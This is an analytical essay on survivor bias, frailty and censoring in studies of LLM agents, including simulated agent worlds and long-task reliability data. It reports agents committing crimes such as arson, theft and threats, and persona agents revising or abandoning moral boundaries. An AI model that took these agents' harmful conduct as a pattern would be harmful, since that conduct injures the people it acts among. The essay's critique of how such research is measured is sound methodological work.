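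In an article on their company's website, Akkil and colleagues report the total crimes in each world. The last column below converts these totals to crimes per living agent per day, with bounds where the dates of death are unknown.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Time until the world ended | Crimes per day | Crimes per living agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 15 days | 0 | 0 |
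| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 15 days | 46 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | about 4 days | 46 | at least 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | at most 7 days | at least 0.3 | at least 0.03 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 days | 23 | 2.3 to 7.8 |

Each row describes one run, which Akkil and colleagues chose as representative from several runs of the same configuration. They write that the general behaviour was consistent but the numbers varied, so small differences between rows mean little.

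The Gemini total is almost four times the Grok total, mainly because the Gemini world lasted almost four times as long. Both worlds had about 46 crimes a day. The Gemini world had ten living agents throughout, since none died and none joined. In the Grok world, the number of living agents fell from ten to zero. If the deaths were spread evenly over the four days, an average of five agents were alive, and the rate was about 9 crimes per living agent per day, twice the Gemini rate. If all ten agents died at the end, the two rates were the same.

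Even the length of the Grok run is uncertain. The paper's daily count of actions that an LLM classifier flagged as suspicious covers six calendar dates for the Grok world, so the run could have lasted little more than four full days if the first and last dates were incomplete. The first date probably was incomplete, because the first punch came at 18:25, within hours of the start. But if the run lasted a full six days, the minimum rate falls to 3.1 crimes per living agent per day, and the Grok agents may have been less violent than the Gemini agents.

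In the mixed world, the number of crimes rose steeply until 8 April, about 11 days into the run, and then levelled off at 352. The paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had developed some internal restraint. It treats the curve's shape as important evidence for what it calls normative drift, in which agents take on the norms of those around them. The passage does not mention that seven agents died, but the web article reports their deaths in the same sentence as the levelling off.

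Akkil and colleagues chose a cumulative count so that bursts and plateaus would stay visible. But a cumulative count can't fall, so it goes flat whether offenders reform or die.

The smaller number of agents can't fully explain the plateau. Before it, the average was at least 3.2 crimes per agent per day, assuming that all ten agents were alive for 11 full days. At that rate, three agents would still have committed nearly 10 crimes a day, and the curve would have kept rising, though more slowly. It flattened instead, so the number of crimes per living agent also fell sharply. Explaining that fall requires knowing which agents died.

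The paper's breakdown by agent lists 237 violations in this world. Flora and Mira, two agents running on Gemini, committed 114 and 102 of them, or 91 per cent of the total. Kade and Lovely, the two agents running on Claude, committed three and none. The paper describes Kade and Lovely as survivors who published a letter welcoming a new agent that never arrived. It doesn't name the third survivor.

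If the third survivor was anyone other than Flora or Mira, the three survivors had committed at most 12 of the 237 violations, or 5 per cent. The deaths would then have flattened the curve almost completely even if no survivor had become more restrained. If the third survivor was Flora or Mira, the survivors had committed between 44 and 49 per cent of the violations. The deaths alone would then have cut crime by about half, and a real change in the survivors' behaviour would be needed to explain the plateau.

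Neither the paper nor the web article gives dates of death, but the paper does report that Flora set 12 fires on day 12. That is 9 April if the count starts on the first date in the log, so she was probably still alive when the plateau began. The paper also says that an analysis Lovely published on day 12 had a sample of five. If that means five living agents, two of the seven deaths came later. The classifier continued to flag between 34 and 61 actions a day from 9 to 12 April, then only three in the last two days. This would fit Flora and Mira both having died by about 12 April.

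The web article also reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal, but every world had a Mira and the article doesn't specify which one. If it was the Mira in the mixed world, the vote removed an agent responsible for 43 per cent of the listed violations.

These clues make a composition effect more likely than restraint, but they don't prove it. The sources' figures also conflict. The breakdown by agent adds up to 237, not 352, even though it includes at least one act of intimidation, which the crime count should leave out. The number of fires attributed to Flora is 28 in one place in the paper and 56 in another. The classifier's figures include failed attempts and diary entries about past crimes, so they can't replace the crime count. Akkil and colleagues write that they have released the logs of each run. A researcher could use the dates of death in those logs to plot each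 survivor's crimes before and after the others died.

Deaths also affect measurements that the researchers took only at the end. Akkil and colleagues measured inequality among living agents only, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal credits and higher when a few own most of them. It was 0.59 in the mixed world, 0.51 in the Gemini world and 0.48 in the Claude world. With the usual formula, the highest possible value is 0.90 for ten agents but only 0.67 for three, so the mixed world was closer to complete inequality than its figure suggests. The Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds have no value because no agents survived, so any average across worlds would leave them out.

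### The same model in different company

Akkil and colleagues also compare each model's behaviour in the mixed world with its behaviour among copies of itself. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok world and 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues interpret the lower rate as suppression by more peaceful neighbours. For Gemini, the rate was 5.3 per cent in the Gemini world and 4.2 per cent in the mixed world.

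A rate per action adjusts for some agents acting for longer than others, but it doesn't make the agents comparable, because those that last longer or act more often count for more in a combined rate. In the mixed world, one GPT-5-mini agent broke the rules in 2.0 per cent of its actions and the other in 0.1 per cent. Their combined rate is 0.5 per cent because the second agent took about four times as many actions. If theft had helped the most violent agents in the Grok world outlive the others, that world's combined rate would have risen without any agent becoming more violent.

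The Grok comparison also involves different roles. In the Grok world, Grok ran all ten characters, including Anchor, the conflict mediator, whose instructions encourage physical confrontations. In the mixed world, Gemini ran Anchor, and Grok ran only the scientist, the intelligence specialist and the capability architect. Living alongside different agents may still explain part of the tenfold difference. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both worlds, over the days when all three agents were alive in both.

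Survivor bias is less of a problem for the Claude agents, because all ten survived in the Claude world and both Claude agents in the mixed world appear to have survived too. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. All three, one threat and two thefts, took place on day 10 and targeted Flora, who had burned down Kade's home. Selective survival can't easily explain this difference, because the same character was present throughout both runs.

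The evidence is thin because it comes from one agent retaliating in one run. Kade also took more than twice as many actions in the mixed world, possibly because fewer living agents shared the turns, and so had more opportunities to break a rule. If each action in the Claude world had carried the mixed world's average risk of a violation, independently of the others, Kade would have had about a 26 per cent chance of committing none there.

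## Does recording every agent on a fixed schedule remove the bias?

Recording every agent at fixed intervals removes one kind of bias, but not survivor bias. A study that records agents only when they change will collect too many records of change, and a fixed schedule corrects this. But an agent that dies early has less time to change under any recording schedule. Both problems arise in MicroVerse, the desert simulation that Ng and colleagues built to measure drift in self-descriptions.

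### The simulation

Twenty-five agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and each can see only two cells in any direction. All run on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each time step, or tick, an agent loses some water and takes one of eight actions, such as moving, trading, talking or attacking. It dies if its water runs out. A machine called the siphon, at the centre of the grid, produces about 37 units of water per tick.

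Eight personas are helpful to some degree, six are neutral, four are self-interested and seven are ruthless. Veyra, for example, is a medic who will not refuse aid to the dying. Hale is a water trader who charges whatever frightened people will pay, and Mire starts with no moral boundaries. The software lets agents break their own boundaries.

Each agent has a fixed original profile that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. It also has a copy, the current file, which it can edit only when it reflects.

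An agent reflects when the importance scores of its new memories add up to a set threshold. It can write down one memory per tick and scores each from 1 to 10. The suggested scores are 1 for an empty cell, 5 for a meeting, 7 for a moment critical to survival and 9 for witnessing a death. With a threshold of 60, seven witnessed deaths or twelve meetings are enough to trigger a reflection. The model then receives both identity files and the most important memories, and decides whether to rewrite the current file. It is told in the prompt that most reflections change nothing.

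In Ng and colleagues' scarcity pilot, agents lost 1, 2 or 3 units of water per tick. Each level had three runs of up to 300 ticks, and the reflection threshold was 60. In their later threshold study, agents lost 2 units per tick, and the reflection threshold was 40, 80 or 150, with one run of 40 ticks at each.

### Scheduled and terminal snapshots

MicroVerse saves an agent's current identity file on three occasions:

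1. Whenever the agent revises the file, the software saves the new version.
2. At fixed intervals, every five ticks in the threshold study, it takes a scheduled snapshot of the file, whether or not anything has changed.
3. At the end of the run, it takes a terminal snapshot, which preserves the last file of every agent, including those that died.

A separate program then compares the moral boundaries in the saved files with those in the original. If a removed line and an added line have almost the same wording, the program counts them as one modified boundary. Otherwise it counts one removal and one addition.

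The threshold study shows why the scheduled snapshots are useful. In the run with a threshold of 40, five of the 25 agents revised their files, once each. If the software had saved files only at revisions, every saved file would have contained a change, even though only 20 per cent of the agents changed.

Statisticians call observation times informative when they are related to the outcome. *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care*, a review of medical research, gives the example of blood pressure. Older patients tend to have higher blood pressure and to be measured more often, so the average of all readings is higher than the average patient's blood pressure.

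*Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* (Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues, 2019) describes four ways observation times can be set. Researchers can examine everyone at regular intervals or at random times, doctors can ask sicker patients to return sooner, or patients can decide when to come. Saving a file only when an agent revises it is like letting patients decide, which is the hardest case to correct because researchers usually don't know why a patient came or stayed away. Scheduled snapshots are like examinations at regular intervals, which avoid this problem.

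In MicroVerse, a complete log of revisions would contain the same information as the scheduled snapshots. An agent's file can't change between reflections, so a researcher who knew every revision and time of death could work out each agent's file at any tick. The snapshots mainly protect against gaps in the log and against treating the revisions as a representative sample.

Scheduled snapshots also can't detect a change that an agent hasn't written down. A MicroVerse snapshot only copies a file, so if an agent starts to behave differently but has not yet reflected, its snapshots show no drift. *ContextEcho* questions copies of a session at up to 12 points, so it can detect changes that the agent has never described.

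### Death ends the chance to revise

Gasparini and colleagues treat the timing of observations and the loss of patients as separate problems, and assume in their analysis that patients don't leave for reasons related to the outcome. Death adds a further difficulty. It prevents later outcomes from happening, as *Tutorial in Joint Modeling and Prediction* (2017) explains, so a better recording schedule can't capture them.

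In an earlier abstract, Ng and colleagues described the scheduled and final snapshots as a way "to mitigate survivor bias". In the full paper, they make the narrower claim that scheduled snapshots reduce the bias from observing agents only when they choose to revise. They add in the limitations that mortality "creates further selection", since a dead agent can no longer change the file that its final snapshot saves.

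The two statements are compatible if "mitigate" means "reduce". Terminal snapshots help because without them a researcher might compare the first and last files of survivors alone. With them, the researcher can measure every agent's change up to its death and calculate how strongly that change is related to survival. But the paper's wording is more accurate, because an agent that dies at tick 10 of a 40-tick run has had only a quarter of a survivor's time to revise its file.

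The scheduled snapshots also appear to stop when an agent dies. Eight snapshots of 25 agents would give 200 records per run, but the three runs in the threshold study have 148, 160 and 144. In the run with 148, the 12 survivors would account for 96 records. The other 52 would come from the 13 agents that died, an average of four each, which suggests they typically died between ticks 20 and 25.

Averages based on these snapshots can therefore show a composition effect. Ng and colleagues plot the average number of moral boundaries per agent at each snapshot. The eight helpful personas start with 15 boundaries in total and the other 17 personas start with 17, so the initial average is 1.28. It would fall to 1.00 if all the helpful agents died, even if no agent edited its file. The survivors would have to add about five boundaries to restore the average. Only eight of the 75 agents in the threshold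 study revised their files, so deaths could easily affect this average more than revisions do.

Giving every surviving agent a questionnaire at the same time does not remove survivor bias. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, gave 180 agents a reserve of 50 units each and charged them 20 units per period. Each agent could take up to 36 units per period from a shared store and needed to average at least 13.75 to last all eight periods. The software removed the 47 agents whose reserves ran out, which made up 22 to 32 per cent of each model's agents. The survivors then answered questions about how much they would take if others took various amounts. Survival depended directly on the behaviour that the questionnaire measured, so the agents that had taken least were missing from the results.

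Downes and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that the bias works against their hypothesis. A rough check supports them for one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Its 45 survivors said they would take about 18 units when others took little, compared with 30 or more among agents whose withdrawals had no consequences. Even if all 15 missing agents had answered 36, the maximum, the average would have risen only to 22.5. Asking each agent the questions just before removing it would have made this check unnecessary.

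### Did scarcity reduce drift or shorten lives?

Ng and colleagues give detailed results for one run at each water cost in the scarcity pilot. The table adds up their figures for the five groups of personas.

| Water lost per tick | Survivors (of 25) | Agents with changed boundaries | Boundaries added minus removed | Earliest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 14 | tick 45 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | tick 11 |
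| 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | tick 11 |

The share of agents with changed boundaries falls from 36 to 16 per cent under greater scarcity, but agents in the harsher runs probably had much less time to change. Ng and colleagues don't report how long the agents lived, but we can estimate it roughly. Ignoring the extra water that agents use when they act or cross desert, an agent that finds no water lives half as long when it loses 2 units per tick as when it loses 1, and a third as long when it loses 3. If agents changed at the same rate per tick in every run, nine changed agents in the mildest run would correspond to about 4.5 and 3 in the other two. The actual number was 4 in both, so shorter lives could explain the whole decline.

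The timing of the changes suggests that scarcity made agents change sooner. In the run with a water cost of 2, four agents changed, each from a different group, and their first changes came at ticks 11, 15, 19 and 39. In the run with a water cost of 1, no agent changed before tick 45. A study that stopped at tick 40 would have found four changed agents in the harsher run and none in the milder one. By the end of the runs, the counts were four and nine.

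The way memories are scored may explain this. In a harsher world, agents face critical moments and see others die sooner, so their memories reach the threshold for reflection earlier. Under scarcity, agents would then reflect more often while alive but die sooner. Seeing another agent die could also bring an agent closer to revising its own files.

One correction is to divide the number of revisions by the time agents were alive. Medical statisticians do this for recurring events, such as hospital admissions, in patients who may die. According to *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (2026), this keeps a treatment from looking better merely because patients die sooner and so have fewer events. But *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* (2026) warns that the comparison is fair only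 if the underlying event rate is constant over time.

The rate varies in MicroVerse, because an agent can't revise its file until its memories reach the threshold. Suppose every agent revises its file once every 20 ticks. An agent that lives for 100 ticks makes five revisions, or 0.05 per tick. An agent that lives for 30 ticks makes one, or 0.033 per tick, and an agent that lives for 15 makes none. Dividing by time alive would therefore still make drift look too low in the harsher runs, where agents die sooner.

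The pilot's data also have problems. The software did not always take scheduled or terminal snapshots, so the record of each agent's identity comes mainly from its revisions. During development, data from one condition could also overlap with database setup for the next. In the runs with water costs of 2 and 3, the same three groups of personas first changed at the same ticks, 11, 15 and 19. This is surprising for separate runs of a model whose replies vary at random. The database fault might explain the match, but Ng and colleagues don't discuss it. They fixed the fault before the threshold study, and they don't treat the pilot as a full test of whether scarcity causes drift.

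### Which agents lived long enough to change?

Mire, a persona that starts without moral boundaries, survived four of the nine pilot runs (44 per cent). The eight helpful personas survived about 5 per cent of the time, or roughly four of 72 attempts. Ng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that ruthlessness helps agents survive, because Mire is a single character that also differed from the helpful agents in its location and actions.

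Finding water may have mattered more to survival than character did. The siphon could in principle meet the basic needs of all 25 agents when each lost 1 unit per tick, 18 agents when each lost 2, and 12 when each lost 3. A test program that navigated perfectly survived all 300 ticks. The agents could see only two cells ahead, so those that started near water or happened to explore in the right direction may have had a large advantage.

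Mire's survival, whatever the reason for it, can bias the measured drift. Mire starts with no boundaries, so its first change can only be an addition. In the detailed run with a water cost of 1, the ruthless group gained nine boundaries overall, and Mire alone added five. Only one of Mire's five protects other people. One neutral and two ruthless agents survived that run, so a study of only the survivors would have included no helpful personas.

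In six of the nine runs, Hale, the water trader, died before it had reflected once. In one long run, it revised its file five times and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception", without ever completing a trade. If Hale made no revisions in the remaining two runs, it averaged 0.56 revisions per run. A reader who saw only that long run would think Hale revised its file far more often than it usually did. Ng and colleagues use the six early deaths to illustrate the selection problem.

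Medical researchers call a related error immortality bias. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes a study which found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. A later analysis of the same data found no significant difference. The winners "had to survive long enough to win", whereas the other actors could die at any age and still count as non-winners. Similarly, agents that revise their files will tend to survive longer than those that don't, because they must first survive long enough to reflect. A researcher comparing the two groups might wrongly conclude that reflection helps agents survive.

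### Changing the threshold for reflection

The threshold study varies how much an agent must experience before it can revise its file. The last column of the table shows the number of revisions per scheduled snapshot.

| Threshold | Survivors (of 25) | Scheduled snapshots | Agents that revised | Average tick of first revision | Revisions per 100 snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 148 | 5 | 18.6 | 3.4 |
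| 80 | 17 | 160 | 2 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 10 | 144 | 1 | 35.0 | 0.7 |

Deaths can't explain most of the fall in revisions in this study. If the snapshots cover only living agents, the number of snapshots is a rough measure of the total time that agents were alive. That number differs by at most 11 per cent between runs, while the number of revisions falls by 80 per cent. The number of survivors varies more, from 10 to 17, even though the water cost is the same. This may be due to chance, since there is only one run at each threshold.

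However, a higher threshold makes the agents that revise their files a more selected group. To reflect even once, an agent that dies at tick 20 must average 2 importance points per tick if the threshold is 40, 4 if it is 80, and 7.5 if it is 150. The last figure is higher than the suggested score for a moment critical to survival. At a threshold of 150, an agent usually has to live through most of the run before it can revise its file.

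In the earlier abstract, Ng and colleagues called the system "threshold-robust", arguing that changing the threshold affected how often agents revised their files but not the direction of drift. The evidence for this is thin. Ruthless agents gained two boundaries that protect others when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80 and none when it was 150. In the paper, Ng and colleagues conclude only that the threshold controls the opportunity to revise, and that eight revised identities are too few to show whether it also affects the content of the revisions.

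### Do agents tend to write about self-deception?

In the pilot's best-known result, the largest theme among the 111 moral boundaries that agents added was the agent's own excuses or inaccurate self-descriptions, with 27 boundaries (24 per cent). Seraveth, a disgraced negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy", and Drusa, a cult leader, resolved not to use spiritual language to hide a desire for power.

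Only agents that lived long enough to reflect could contribute to this count. In the three runs with detailed results, 17 of 75 agents changed their boundaries. The others may have had no changes to make, or may have died before they could make any. The 24 per cent figure is also a share of boundaries, so an agent counts once for each boundary it wrote. If ten agents each added one boundary about theft, and one long-lived agent added ten about self-deception, half of all added boundaries would concern self-deception, although only one agent in eleven wrote about it.

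Living longer may also affect what an agent writes. An agent that has searched for water for 100 ticks has more failures to explain than one that dies after 20, so it may be more likely to write about its own excuses. In that case, self-deception would have been a less common theme if the other agents had lived just long enough to reflect once. But their first reflections might also have been about self-deception, and the published totals aren't enough to tell. A researcher with the saved files could compare the boundaries that agents added early in each run, before most of the deaths, with those that long-lived agents added later.

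The prompts may also have encouraged the theme. Ng and colleagues wrote in the earlier abstract that it emerged "unprompted", and the instructions never mention self-deception. But they point out in the paper that the reflection prompt shows agents their original and current selves and asks whether they have changed, which may invite this kind of language. Some personas also start with related ideas. For example, Seraveth's original values include trusting no one fully, "least of all myself".

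Ng and colleagues are cautious about the result. They identified the theme only after seeing the data, and no independent reviewers have repeated the classification. They have not yet run the simulation without personas, so they can't tell how much of the language comes from the model's training. They also write that a revised boundary is not evidence of self-knowledge or of a stable change in values.

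## Does a falling failure rate mean that agents become more stable?

Some studies record when each agent first breaks a commitment or contradicts itself. The failure rate in these studies often falls over time, but this doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more stable. The rate at each step covers only the agents that have not yet failed. If the least stable agents fail first, the rate falls even when no agent changes, because the remaining agents were more stable from the start. A group's average score can change for the same reason.

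### Survival curves, hazards and censoring

The statistical methods for studying the time until an event are called survival analysis. "Survival" here means only that the event hasn't happened yet, so an agent that breaks a promise has stopped surviving in this sense even if it keeps running. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the event happens at step t, among agents to which it has not yet happened. The survival curve S(t) is the share of agents still without the event after step t:

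S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

Suppose a researcher follows ten conversations. Two fail at step 1, so the hazard is 2/10, or 0.20. Two of the remaining eight fail at step 2, a hazard of 0.25. The budget then runs out for two conversations that have not failed, which leaves four. One of these fails at step 3, again a hazard of 0.25. The estimated share of conversations without a failure after three steps is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45.

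The two conversations that ran out of budget are right-censored, which means the researcher knows only that any failure would have come after step 2. Counting them as successes would give a survival share of 50 per cent, and leaving them out would give 37.5 per cent. The calculation above, the Kaplan-Meier method, counts them for as long as they ran. Censoring is hard to avoid when failures are rare. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) counts how many replies a model generates before an unsafe one, and points out that unsafe replies may be too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

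The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censored conversations would have gone on to fail at the same rate as those that continued. Studies of people show that this assumption can be wrong. *Association of attrition with mortality* (Akasaki, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2020) followed 10,012 British civil servants for an average of 28 years. Participants who stopped responding had about 1.55 times the hazard of death of those who kept responding, even after adjustment for age, employment grade, smoking and other factors. The study could measure this difference because a national register recorded deaths among people who no longer answered questionnaires, but there is no comparable record of whether a crashed conversation would later have failed.

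### A falling hazard in a group that does not change

Even without censoring, a group's hazard can fall when no individual's risk does. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls the longer they have been free. Each prisoner may be growing more law-abiding, or there may be two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a constant risk. In the second case, the incorrigible soon return to prison, so the rate among those still free approaches the rate of the reformed.

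Statisticians call a person's underlying risk frailty. If π(t) is the share of frail members among those still at risk, the group's hazard is

h(t) = π(t) · h_frail + (1 − π(t)) · h_robust

Suppose 100 frail agents each have a 40 per cent chance of failing at every step, and 100 robust agents have a 5 per cent chance.

| Step | Frail agents left | Robust agents left | Group hazard | Share of failures from frail agents |
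|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 22.5% | 89% |
| 2 | 60 | 95 | 18.5% | 83% |
| 3 | 36 | 90 | 15.0% | 76% |
| 4 | 22 | 86 | 12.0% | 67% |

The group's failure rate almost halves while every agent's risk of failure stays the same. The group's rate can fall even if every agent becomes less stable. If each agent's risk rises by a tenth at every step, the group's failure rate still falls from 22.5 per cent at step 1 to 20.4, 17.6 and 14.6 per cent at the next three steps, although an agent that reaches step 4 is a third more likely to fail there than it was at step 1.

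Frailty also distorts comparisons between conditions. Suppose a stressful prompt doubles every agent's hazard, to 80 per cent for frail agents and 10 per cent for robust ones. The group hazard is then 45.0 per cent at step 1, twice the rate without the prompt, but falls to 22.7 per cent at step 2 and 13.3 per cent at step 3. The unstressed group's hazard at step 3 is 15.0 per cent, so the stressed group now looks more stable, because stress has already removed nearly all of its frail agents. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* describes the same kind of crossover between human populations, in which a disadvantaged group appears to have lower mortality at old ages. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* warns that when the gap between two groups narrows over time, the cause could be either selection or a real weakening of the effect.

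### Do agents improve during long tasks?

This problem is central to a recent debate about the reliability of AI agents. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time explained METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so 50 per cent becomes 25 per cent.

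Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and wrote that models "get better over time". The value for humans was about 0.37, which means their hazard fell more steeply. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents' hazards probably do fall.

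But Ord had warned in a footnote to his original essay that mixing easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task were constant. The later article does not address this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the other half. It then succeeds at 45 per cent of one-hour tasks and 36 per cent of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that matched the one-hour result would predict 20 per cent for two-hour tasks. The human figure also combines people of different ability, a further problem that Ord raised in 2025.

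The time axis in these data is the length of the task, not how long an agent has been working. The curves compare success on short tasks with success on long ones, so they don't show whether an agent makes fewer mistakes in its second hour than in its first. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are hard to separate here, and that a curve without the Weibull assumption fits about equally well. A more direct test would be to repeat one task many times and record when each attempt goes wrong.

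### The claim-or-defer experiment

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measures how long agents take to give in to temptation. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or eats its marshmallow, and eating ends the episode.

The personas varied in age (child, adult, senior or none given) and in attitude to marshmallows (craving, liking, neutral or none given). The agents also varied in whether they saw what others did and whether they had to question themselves before acting. This makes 64 conditions for each of eight model families. The study has 84,540 trajectories, each following one agent until it eats or reaches the end. The models are small or date from 2024 and 2025.

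The paper reports that 17.6 per cent of agents ate early. This figure appears to be an average over the combinations of model and condition, since the 14,025 early exits are 16.6 per cent of all trajectories. About 6 per cent ate at the first opportunity, and the hazard was low afterwards.

Differences between personas explain at least some of this pattern. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult persona, and 5.60 times as high for a senior. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the early spike largely disappeared and the hazard became flatter, as one would expect if a few frail personas caused the spike.

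The reasons agents gave for eating also changed over time. An LLM sorted the last thought before each exit into seven categories, and its labels matched those of human raters well on a sample. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6 per cent of exits in steps 0 to 5, but only 16.0 per cent in steps 14 to 19. In the late exits, 42.4 per cent of agents weighed costs and benefits, and 19.7 per cent cited fatigue.

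These figures can't show any agent changing its reasons, because each agent gives only one reason, when it leaves. If frail agents in the 200-agent example always cited impulse and robust ones always cited costs and benefits, impulse would be the reason given for 89 per cent of exits at step 1, 67 per cent at step 4 and about 1 per cent at step 15.

A rough calculation suggests that a change in the mix of models could explain much of the shift. GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite cited impulse in 58.5, 50.7 and 47.3 per cent of their exits. Weighted by number of exits, the average for these three is 50 per cent, which implies about 20 per cent for the other five models combined. If the three models accounted for three quarters of the early exits and none of the late ones, the impulse share would fall from about 43 to about 20 per cent without any model's reasons changing.

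That is an extreme case, and it probably overstates the effect. Llama's hazard rises again in the last steps, so some late exits must come from an impulsive model. Costs and benefits are cited in 69.9 per cent of Qwen3-235B's exits, but the paper describes that model's hazard as nearly flat in one passage and as spiking early in another. If the early spike is right, many of these exits came early, which works against the shift. Personas could strengthen the shift, because impulse was cited in 53.8 per cent of exits by child personas, the quickest to leave, compared with 18.7 per cent for seniors.

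Part of the shift is almost certainly due to time itself. An agent at the first step hasn't waited, so it has little basis for saying it is tired of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that later steps make such reasons more natural, or that models have learned how people talk about self-control. They don't consider whether the reasons change because the mix of remaining agents changes, although they recognise this kind of effect in a caption, where they explain that average exposure to peers who ate can fall over time because the most exposed agents have left.

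The paper and its appendices break the reasons down by step, by model and by persona, but not by step within a single model or persona, so the published results can't show whether the shift holds within either. The researchers plan to release the trajectory logs and labels, which would make this easy to check. Each combination of model and condition has about 165 trajectories. Agents in the same combination start with the same instructions and differ only through random sampling and, in the group conditions, their peers' behavior. If the shift also appeared among these agents, fixed traits could hardly explain it.

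Agents themselves could plausibly change too. Each prompt includes the history of the episode, so an agent that has chosen to wait five times reads those choices before making the sixth. This could make it more likely to keep waiting, which might partly explain why the early hazard falls. Comparing identical agents over time would reveal this effect.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that agents that wait longer contradict themselves more. The share of exits in which the agent argued both for waiting and for eating rose from 0.8 per cent in the early steps to 2.8 per cent in the late ones. But this share was 4.6 per cent for Devstral-Small-2505 and about 0.9 per cent for the other models combined. Devstral's hazard also rises late. If it supplied hardly any of the early exits and half of the late ones, the change in the mix of models would explain the whole increase.

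### Does accumulated drift protect a conversation?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) conclude in *Time-To-Inconsistency* that conversations which have drifted further are less likely to fail. They asked models 700 exam-style questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. A simulated user then challenged the answer up to eight times, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. A conversation failed at the first incorrect answer. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns.

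"Drift" here means the distance between consecutive user messages, calculated from embeddings as in SPASM. It does not measure persona drift or changes in the model's answers. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far, and it starts at zero on turn 1.

Li and colleagues found that a large jump between messages raised the risk of failure, while cumulative drift lowered it. Their two main methods were a Cox model, which compares conversations that fail at a given turn with others still at risk at that turn, and an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much a variable lengthens or shortens the time until failure. In the second model, cumulative drift was associated with a time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. In the February 2026 version, they still describe cumulative drift as "genuinely protective" and say the effect is not a statistical artefact.

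The result from the accelerated failure time model could be due to immortal time bias, the error behind the claim that Academy Award winners live longer. A conversation has to last long enough to accumulate drift. Suppose every message differs from the one before by 0.5, and that this has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has accumulated 0.5, and one that lasts to turn 8 has accumulated 3.5. The longest conversations would always have the most drift, so using these totals to explain how long conversations last would make drift look strongly protective.

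Whether this happened depends on how the researchers calculated the totals. The accelerated failure time model uses one summary of drift per conversation, and the paper doesn't say whether that summary stops at the first wrong answer. If it does, the totals depend on how long each conversation lasted, which creates the bias. Including all eight messages or averaging over turns would avoid this bias.

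Another result in the paper makes this harder to settle. Conversations in the top quarter of cumulative drift reportedly had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with more than 7.8 for the low-risk group, which is the opposite of what a protective effect would produce. The result would also be odd if the totals stopped at failure, because the conversations with the highest totals should then mostly be the longest. However, the paper gives different medians for each statistical method, which suggests that the groups were based on each method's predicted risk and not on drift.

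The Cox model avoids immortal time bias if it uses the drift accumulated by each turn, because it then compares conversations that have lasted equally long. Cumulative drift also lowered the hazard in that model, so immortal time bias can't be the whole explanation. Frailty could explain the rest, because a conversation that has had several abrupt changes without an error was probably more robust from the start.

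Suppose 100 conversations receive gentle messages and 100 receive abrupt ones, and half of each group are frail. Gentle messages make 10 per cent of the frail conversations fail, and abrupt messages make 80 per cent fail. No robust conversation fails. The gentle group then has 45 frail and 50 robust conversations left, and the abrupt group has 10 frail and 50 robust. If the next message makes half the remaining frail conversations fail, the failure rate is 24 per cent in the gentle group but only 8 per cent in the abrupt group. Past drift therefore looks protective, although its only effect was to make frail conversations fail. The Cox regression adjusts for the LLM, subject and difficulty band, but within a band, an LLM will still find its answers to some questions easier to defend than others.

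The user's challenges come from eight fixed templates, so a large jump may also simply mean that an insult followed a polite question. The statistical models include the length of each message but not its type, and can't fully separate the effect of changing the subject or tone from the effect of the insult.

Researchers could test whether cumulative drift protects a model by randomly assigning conversations to gentle or abrupt sequences of the same eight messages. They could then compare the share of conversations still correct at the end, counting early failures in the total. If drift does protect the model, abrupt sequences should gain an advantage in later turns that is large enough to show up in that share, or at least to offset some of the early failures.

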